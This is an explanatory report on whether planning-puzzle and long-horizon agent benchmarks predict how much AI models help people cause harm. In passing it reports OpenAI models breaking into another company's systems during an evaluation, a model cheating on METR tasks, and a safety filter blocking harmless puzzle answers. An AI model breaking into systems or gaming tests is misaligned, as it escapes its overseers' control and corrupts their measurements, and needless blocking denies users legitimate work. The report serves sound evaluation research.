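# Whether planning benchmark scores predict AI misuse uplift

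## What would it mean for a benchmark to predict misuse uplift?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer specialist questions in biology and, with access to tools, carry out long tasks on their own. People who want to cause harm can use those abilities too. Misuse uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Measuring it directly requires experiments with people, which can take months. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that yield a score, are much quicker, so developers and policymakers use them for early evidence of danger. Planning benchmarks look especially relevant because a serious attack involves many steps that must happen in a workable order.

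People draw opposite conclusions from planning scores. One is that misuse risk is low because models plan badly. Saba came close to this view in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a blog post from the GPT-4 period. He reasoned that an entity that wants to cause harm must make a plan, split it into subgoals and recognise when it has reached each one before starting the next. In his view, a language model cannot tell what is true, so it cannot tell when a subgoal is complete. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, joked in a column for Communications of the ACM that anyone could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem.

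Neither text is about misuse. Saba set aside the damage people do by misusing a knife or nuclear energy, and Kambhampati's joke concerned a model acting alone. Concluding from them that misuse risk is low assumes that the model's weakness also limits a person using it, and Kambhampati's own analysis gives a reason to doubt that. He separated planning knowledge (which actions exist, what each one requires, what recipes people usually follow) from assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. He thought language models were good sources of the knowledge and that humans could do the checking and refining, but a malicious user could do that too.

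Published arguments seldom state outright the alarming conclusion that misuse risk is rising because planning scores are rising. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes close. To explain why cyber threats are arriving sooner than others, it cites growth in the length of cyber tasks that models complete unaided. Those tasks resemble the harm in question, so the same inference from a general planning score would need more support. The article also warns that an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability.

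Both conclusions assume that planning scores are informative about misuse uplift. A low score is reassuring only if planning is a bottleneck, so that a model with a low score cannot give much help, while a rising score is alarming only if further gains in planning keep increasing uplift. If planning were necessary for an attack but attackers also lacked materials or manual skill, a low score would still be reassuring, but a rising score might mean very little. If attackers could do their own planning, both arguments would fail.

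### The arithmetic of uplift

A particular kind of person has some chance, p0, of completing a particular harmful task with the tools they would otherwise use, and some chance, p1, when they also have the AI system. Uplift can be expressed as the difference, p1 − p0, in percentage points, or as the ratio, p1 / p0.

The difference between two success rates and their ratio can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 6% and trained specialists' from 40% to 60%. Specialists gain more in percentage points (20 versus 4), but novices gain more as a ratio (3 times versus 1.5 times). If each group makes 1,000 attempts, the model adds 40 successes among novices and 200 among specialists. If novices make 1,000 attempts and specialists make only 50, it adds 40 and 10. An estimate of total harm therefore needs the difference in success rates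 and the number of attempts, which can't be worked out from the ratio alone.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nonetheless propose the ratio as the main metric, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. When p0 is zero the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But a small trial could easily record a p0 of zero by chance. If the true p0 is 2%, a control group of 20 people will have no successes about two times in three. Ratios of graded scores are also not ratios of chances of success, and they depend on where the scale starts. A written plan that improves from 20 marks to 40 has doubled its score, but if a blank page already earns 10 marks, the plan's margin over a blank page has tripled, from 10 to 30.

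*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK government's AI institute uses it for help given to bad actors in causing real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions, in comparisons that don't include human performance. The word also implies improvement, but p1 − p0 can be negative if a model misleads the person relying on it.

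No single number describes a model's uplift, because p0 depends on the actor. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes states from organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors with little expertise. An actor who would probably succeed without the model has less to gain from it. CSIS describes a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs (money, materials, staff, skill) and the model adds some of the missing ones. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that a modest improvement for a state may still matter more in absolute terms, because the state can combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories.

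The choice of comparison tools matters just as much. Imagine a novice who succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine, 5% with last year's chatbots and 6% with a new model. The new model gives 4 points of uplift over the search engine, which is AI's total contribution, and 1 point over last year's chatbots, which is what releasing the new model changes. NIST recommends a baseline that includes existing models, which gives the smaller figure. An uplift trial compares people given an AI system with people who have only the internet, so it is meant to measure the larger one. The larger figure is getting harder to isolate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now build AI into their results, and gives "2023 level online resources" as one developer's definition of the control condition.

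### Five families of measure

Researchers can get evidence about misuse from five broad kinds of test. The sample tasks below are invented and harmless, but their form is typical.

| Measure | Sample task | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|
| Planning puzzle | Block C sits on block A; block B is on the table. Moving one uncovered block at a time, build a tower with A on B and B on C. | A legal sequence of moves that reaches the goal |
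| Long-horizon agent benchmark | Using a command line, find and repair a fault in an unfamiliar accounting program. A skilled engineer needs three hours. | A program that passes its checks |
| Knowledge test | Which gas makes bread dough rise? | The correct answer |
| Troubleshooting test | A loaf rose well in the bowl but came out of the oven flat and dense. What went wrong, and what should the baker change? | A diagnosis and remedy that experts accept |
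| End-to-end execution test | Starting from flour, water, salt and yeast, bake a loaf of a stated height and texture. | The loaf |

The planning puzzle has a formal goal and formal rules. Its solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. A solver who clears A and then puts it onto B has met half the goal but must undo that move to put B onto C. This is the kind of interference between steps that Kambhampati had in mind. Long-horizon agent benchmarks replace the formal rules with a realistic working environment in which the model sees the results of its actions. The score is often a time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

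The three bread tasks are about similar things but require different skills. Someone can know about carbon dioxide and correctly explain why a loaf collapsed, yet still bake a dense loaf because they have never felt when dough is ready. This kind of practical skill, learned by doing and hard to put into words, is called tacit knowledge. End-to-end tests include it when a person does the work with the model's help. In computing, a model can also attempt every step alone, for instance in a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks don't affect real systems.

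How much we can learn about misuse from a test depends on how its task relates to the harmful one, and NIST describes several cases. Some tests closely match the misuse task, and others use a safe substitute that demands the same capabilities. A test may cover only one step of the harmful process, and failing that step can strongly indicate that the model would fail at the whole. Another test may use a task that experts confidently consider easier than the misuse task, so failure again suggests that the model couldn't do the harmful one. NIST would accept evidence from distantly related tasks only where a large error is tolerable.

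The argument that low planning scores are reassuring assumes that planning puzzles are either a step in the harmful task or easier than it. It isn't clear that they are either. Attacks don't involve stacking blocks, and puzzle designers can make instances far more intricate than the loose scheduling a practical project requires. A person using the model may also succeed where the model alone fails. NIST observes that many tasks don't divide simply into a human part and an AI part, and that for these tasks only the combined performance of the two is directly meaningful.

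### Prediction, and prediction beyond general ability

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) places it under criterion validity, the correlation between an evaluation score and some external standard. Here that standard would be misuse uplift, so a planning benchmark has predictive validity if, across models, knowing the score improves an estimate of the uplift.

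That is a fairly weak test, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, a pattern researchers attribute to a general capability factor. Newer models are also better at most things, so almost any two scores that rose over the same years will correlate. A stricter test is incremental validity, the forecasting power a score adds once other scores are known. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lee Sechrest in 1963. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adapts it to AI leaderboards by comparing predictions from a single general index with predictions from a richer set of scores. Zhu also uses release dates to separate what a benchmark measures from general progress over time.

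Six imaginary models show how the two kinds of validity come apart. The last column gives uplift from an equally imaginary trial.

| Model | Planning score | Troubleshooting score | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 8 |
| F | 70 | 60 | 8 |

Planning scores correlate with uplift at about 0.85, which most people would call strong. But when two models have equal troubleshooting scores, the better planner gives no more uplift. B plans much better than A and gives the same uplift, and the same holds for D against C and F against E. Once the troubleshooting score is known, the planning score does not improve the prediction. B and C have equal planning scores, but C troubleshoots better and gives 3 points more uplift. An analyst who saw only the planning scores would forecast uplift fairly well but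 would be wrong about why the forecast worked. The forecast would fail as soon as a developer improved planning without improving troubleshooting.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing this with real data, using the regression U ~ β1BM1 + β2BM2 + … + βnBMn. U is the uplift measured in completed trials, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from the data. Analysts could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and keep human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues expect the useful predictors to differ by field. They suggest instruction-following and graduate biology exams for biological risk, and coding and penetration-testing challenges for cyber risk. Planning puzzles are not among these examples, though a regression could include them and estimate their weight.

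The obstacle is the small number of trials. Each model tested on people adds one data point, and with as many benchmarks as data points, a regression can usually fit any outcome perfectly, even if it can't predict the results for new models. Common practices would make it easier to combine results from different laboratories, but according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments until March 2026, consistent practices for valid AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

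### Choosing an outcome to predict

Real attacks would be the natural outcome for a benchmark to predict, but the most harmful kinds are too rare to measure a model's effect on them reliably. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds once a decade on average, and a new model triples that rate. Over one year of the model's use, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about 90% without the model and 74% with it, so a year without attacks would barely distinguish this model from a harmless one.

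Ordinary cybercrime is common enough to count, but the counts don't reveal p0, what the same attacker would have managed without the model. Also, not every AI incident involves misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal evaluation. CSIS treated the incident as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment, and according to OpenAI, the models were looking for test solutions. The incident is evidence of what models can do, but there was no malicious user whose chances with and without the model could be compared.

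So researchers use uplift trials, some of them in laboratories, and simulations such as cyber ranges instead. These make p0 and p1 observable, but under conditions that differ from a real attack. NIST notes that evaluators may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, resources or niche expertise, and that realistic emulation can itself be dangerous or unethical. Volunteers therefore work on a safe task, often for a short time and with no wish to hurt anyone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task, setting and model.

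Trials also need more participants when success is rare. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 97 people per group, while a rise from 2% to 6% takes about 375. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detection because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and this would require even larger groups. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, and that they should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what participants do. That may well be the better way to learn how uplift arises, but it does not provide the comparable numbers needed to test predictive validity.

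Grading written plans or intermediate steps is cheaper and lets more participants score above zero, but it moves the outcome further from completed harm. Researchers then need to validate the substitute task too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. Their appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is a much weaker standard because it corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. For the most dangerous tasks, nobody can run the final comparison, so the validation has to come from similar but safer tasks.

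Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.7 with trial results, and trial results correlate at 0.5 with real-world uplift. Researchers can measure the first correlation but have to justify the second mostly by argument. If the benchmark is related to real-world uplift only through what the trial measures, its correlation with that uplift is the product of the two, 0.35. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.97.

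## What do planning puzzles measure, and how well do current models solve them?

Planning puzzles are the easiest to score of all the tests that might forecast misuse uplift. Researchers can generate unlimited new problems at any difficulty, and a computer can check each answer without an expert. Many of the puzzles come from the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners, which are conventional programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The best-known puzzle is Blocksworld.

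### A three-block problem, step by step

The tower problem among the earlier sample tasks was a Blocksworld problem, with C on A at the start and A on B on C as the goal. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, adapted puzzles like this one for language models. Their rules include a hand that can hold one block, so every move takes two actions. The solver has four kinds of action:

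- Pick up a block from the table. The hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it.
- Put a held block down on the table.
- Unstack a block from another block. The hand must be empty and the upper block clear.
- Stack a held block on another block, which must be clear.

At the start, B and C are clear and the hand is empty. This plan works:

| Action | Facts it requires | Arrangement afterwards |
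|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C is clear | B on C; A on the table; hand empty |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
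| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is clear | A on B, B on C; hand empty |

A program called a validator checks a plan in the same way. Before each action, it looks for the required facts and rejects the plan if one is missing. For example, if a solver stacks A on B too early, the validator rejects the later attempt to pick up B. After the last action, it compares the final arrangement with the goal. A plan can include extra actions, since the validator doesn't compare it with a reference solution. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 used six actions on a problem that needs four, and its plan counted as correct.

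Three blocks can stand on the table in 13 different arrangements, five blocks in 501, and ten in about 59 million, so a solver that tried every possibility would soon run out of time. A solver can instead put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, as the plan above does. This method always works, though the plan is often longer than necessary. A solver that knows the method needs hardly any search but still has to keep track of every block correctly. A good Blocksworld score can therefore come from search, from a remembered method and careful tracking, or from a mixture of these.

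### Separating search from recall

Language models have read a lot about stacking things, and words such as "block" and "pick up" connect the puzzle to that text. PlanBench includes disguised versions of the puzzle to test how much models rely on this connection. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", unstacking "feast" and stacking "overcome". If A is on B, A "craves" B. The plan in the table becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B". Another version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits. The disguise doesn't affect classical planners because they never use the meanings of names. A model that searches for a plan should also cope, but one that recalls similar plans should do much worse.

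Early models did badly even when the problems weren't disguised. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models on 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. GPT-3 solved 6, and a version trained to follow instructions solved 41. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 solved it. GPT-4 later solved 206 of the 600 problems in PlanBench. By September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had reached 62.6%, the best result among the ordinary chat models compared in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). None of those models reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt included a key for translating the strange words back. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because its safety filter blocked the answers as potentially dangerous, perhaps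 in response to words like "attack" and "pain".

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, attributed the collapse to what he calls approximate retrieval. On this view, a model assembles a plan word by word from patterns in its training text, rather than looking up a stored one as a database would. The result can look like a plan but fail when someone carries it out. He compares the puzzles to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when it was new but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a position paper he co-wrote, recommends having a model propose plans and a separate program check them. In his group's tests, this arrangement reached 82% on part of the Blocksworld set.

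In the same month, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. In tests by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. It solved only about 24% of 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. It identified just 27% of problems with impossible goals as impossible, and wrote a full plan for more than half of them. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

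Obfuscation is an imperfect test of search because unfamiliar names also make a problem harder to read. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while leaving the rules and the shortest plans unchanged. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every term renamed. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or against the rules. People would probably also make more mistakes if the names were sixteen-character strings. High scores on disguised puzzles are therefore easier to interpret than low ones, because a fall in score shows that a model depends on familiar names but doesn't show that it can't search.

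### Competition-level problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 much harder problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid), delivering passengers by elevator, and serving sandwiches to children with allergies. The usual PlanBench problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, but the new set went up to 477 blocks and included plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a validator checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

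| Solver | Type | Solved, plain names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
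| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners. A lead that small depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the sandwich problems, which repeat the same actions many times, while the planner solved 23. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the planner 31. Without the sandwich problems, the planner would lead by 211 to 201. The best model therefore seems roughly level with the best planners, a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which solved nothing. Anyone who still argues that misuse risk is low because language models can't solve planning puzzles is relying on results from older models.

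The results on disguised problems don't fit the approximate-retrieval account well. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved problems to 0, much as Kambhampati would have predicted, but GPT-5 lost only about a quarter of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6%. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it sometimes identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, a floor-painting puzzle and a delivery puzzle from their structure alone, so training on similar problems may have helped it there. It never identified the other four domains. Yet its total fell by 7 problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

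It is less clear that Gemini was searching. In Blocksworld it often used the shortcut of first moving every block onto the table, which a critic could call retrieving a method instead of a plan. That objection matters less for forecasting what a model can do than it did in 2024, because the models' methods now produce valid plans of more than 200 steps on newly generated problems. The comparison accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

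The classical planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Measurements of uplift should include these planners in the baseline, because researchers published good ones years ago and a language model adds little to them when someone already has a formally specified problem. If solving such problems were what held attackers back, classical planners would already have helped them. However, planners can't start from an ordinary description of a situation, so someone has to write out every fact, action and rule first.

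Language models can translate some planning problems from plain English into a formal planning language, which a classical planner can then solve. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of Mystery Blocksworld problems on its own and all of them with the planner. A model with a low unaided score can therefore still do well with ordinary software. But the method doesn't always help, and on hard Sokoban problems it cut Gemini-2.5-flash's success rate from 78% to 20%.

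Working alone, Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% of the same Mystery problems, almost three times GPT-5.4's rate. GPT-5-mini marked the answers by comparing each plan with a reference solution. When it marked GPT-5.4's Mystery answers repeatedly, the score varied by 6 points, so marking explains little of the gap. GPT-5.4 also scored below the 52.8% that the much older o1-preview achieved, so differences in prompts, or in how much the models reasoned before answering, may have contributed. Two laboratories could therefore easily report very different planning scores for the same model.

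### One score, two abilities

A single planning score may also combine abilities that improve at different rates. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions to 11 small open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most of the questions were about parts of planning. Some were about the next step, such as which actions are legal now or what will be true after a particular action. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether a situation can ever arise or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

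Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, which estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the gap between them into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. They compared this with versions that have two, three or four abilities, and preferred one that multiplies two probabilities:

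P(correct) = σ(θ1 − b1) × σ(θ2 − b2)

Suppose a model's first ability is 3 units above what a question demands and its second is 2 units below. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the two gaps would add up to 1 and the chance would be σ(1), or 73%. Multiplying the chances fitted the data better than adding the gaps. The two-ability version did modestly better than the one-ability version, correctly predicting 86.1% of the answers that Huang and colleagues had held back, compared with 84.7%.

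They call the abilities operational reasoning, which covers legal actions and their immediate effects, and structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable across the whole problem. Operational reasoning improved in larger models and when models reasoned at length before answering, but structural enumeration stayed roughly flat. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable situations correctly. Its score rose to 70.0% when the researchers gave it a verified list of everything reachable, but fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

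Scores also depended heavily on the question format. On the hardest type, about which actions can ever become possible, models that reasoned before answering were right 63% of the time on yes/no questions, but only about 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. Guessing gets half of yes/no questions right, so models can score well in that format even if they can almost never produce the answer.

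Huang and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the competition problems doesn't show whether the strongest models have the same split, because a solver can find one valid plan without being able to list everything that is reachable. If they do, two of them could have the same planning score but quite different strengths.

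### Puzzles with hidden rules

In all the puzzles so far, the solver receives a complete list of rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player has to discover the rules by acting and watching what changes. People can solve all of these puzzles. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

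The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, which the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view. The extra 37 points came from the software, since the model was the same, so it is hard to treat a puzzle score as a fixed property of a model. Reassuring scores can also go out of date quickly. An argument made in March that models were helpless when nobody told them the rules would no longer have held about half a year later.

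### What the puzzles leave out

In PlanBench's puzzles, the starting facts are complete and true, and every legal action has exactly the effects that the rules list. A baker can't count on either. The yeast may be dead or the oven may run cold, and the baker may not notice until the loaf comes out flat. The baker then has to work out which step failed. A validator would have approved the plan, because every step was legal under the rules.

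PlanBench includes a replanning test, in which something changes partway through a plan and the solver has to make a new one. For example, a block that was in the hand turns up on top of another block. GPT-4 solved 289 of 600 such problems. But the prompt states exactly what changed, so the solver doesn't have to notice a problem or find its cause. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles leave out information that a player can recover by trying things. With physical materials, each attempt also uses up time and supplies, and an unclear result may not reveal much. Long-horizon agent benchmarks, which are used to measure time horizons, include more of these difficulties because the model has to work with software that can fail.

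The puzzles also leave out the person using the model. Kambhampati warns that people who repeatedly prompt a model may unintentionally steer it to the right answer, like the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. It makes sense to exclude such help when measuring a model's own planning, but a measure of uplift has to include it.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues asked 45 people to solve a Blocksworld problem and gave 22 of them a plan suggested by the instruction-following version of GPT-3, which solved about 7% of such problems alone. With the suggestion, 18 of 22 people succeeded (82%), compared with 17 of 23 (74%) without it. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to +32, so the suggestions may have helped, done nothing or made things worse. Most people could solve the puzzle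 without help, which left little room for improvement, and detecting a gain of this size reliably would take more than 400 people per group. Four of the 22 believed the suggested plan was correct, and two of those four submitted it as their answer.

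## What do long-horizon agent benchmarks add to planning puzzles?

The hardest Blocksworld plans in the last section ran to hundreds of steps, but the solver could write out every step before moving a block. Long-horizon agent benchmarks mostly use tasks whose steps can't all be planned in advance. The best-known results come from METR, a research non-profit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks these results, gives debugging a complex system as a typical task of several hours. Each fix reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

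### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR reports a time horizon for each model, and the calculation has four steps:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.
2. **Run the model.** The model generally gets the same instructions and tools as the people, and makes six attempts at each task. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
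3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. About four people attempted a typical task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. They write METR's curve as

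log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

Two published horizons are enough to recover the curve. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and log 4, or 1.386, at 80%. So β is 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds.

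An eight-hour task is 1.66 times as long as the 50% horizon, or 0.73 doublings. The log-odds of success are −0.405 × 0.73 = −0.297, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.297), or about 43%. The table compares this curve with a simpler model in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, a possibility Toby Ord explores in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

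| Human time | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

METR's curve is much flatter, so a "five-hour" model fails a fair number of short tasks and might complete some that take a week. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. But the rough figure suggests that such a model would be very unreliable in a project where every step has to work the first time.

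One likely reason for the flat curve is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, whereas this would have happened about 60% of the time if the attempts had been independent.

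How failures are distributed across tasks matters for misuse because a person can run a model again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If instead, as with GPT-5, the model always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third, and had a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, the figure would be 62.5%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67%. The person would also have to recognise which attempt succeeded, whereas METR uses a scoring program to do this.

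A horizon also doesn't measure p0, the user's chance of success without the model. METR's human times come from skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task that takes one of them ten minutes may be impossible for a novice, so a model with a ten-minute horizon could give the novice a lot of uplift and the professional almost none.

### The latest horizons

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Its two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the limit of its ability, and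 Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only by the low standard of 50% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its horizon at 80% success as about 4 hours.

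METR's June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. Neither extreme is obviously right for judging misuse. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the intended work, but the ability to find unintended routes could help an attacker.

A model's estimated horizon can also change when only the tasks change. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5. METR corrected its statistical method in March, which changed the estimates again.

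METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so the working week is best treated as a rough estimate.

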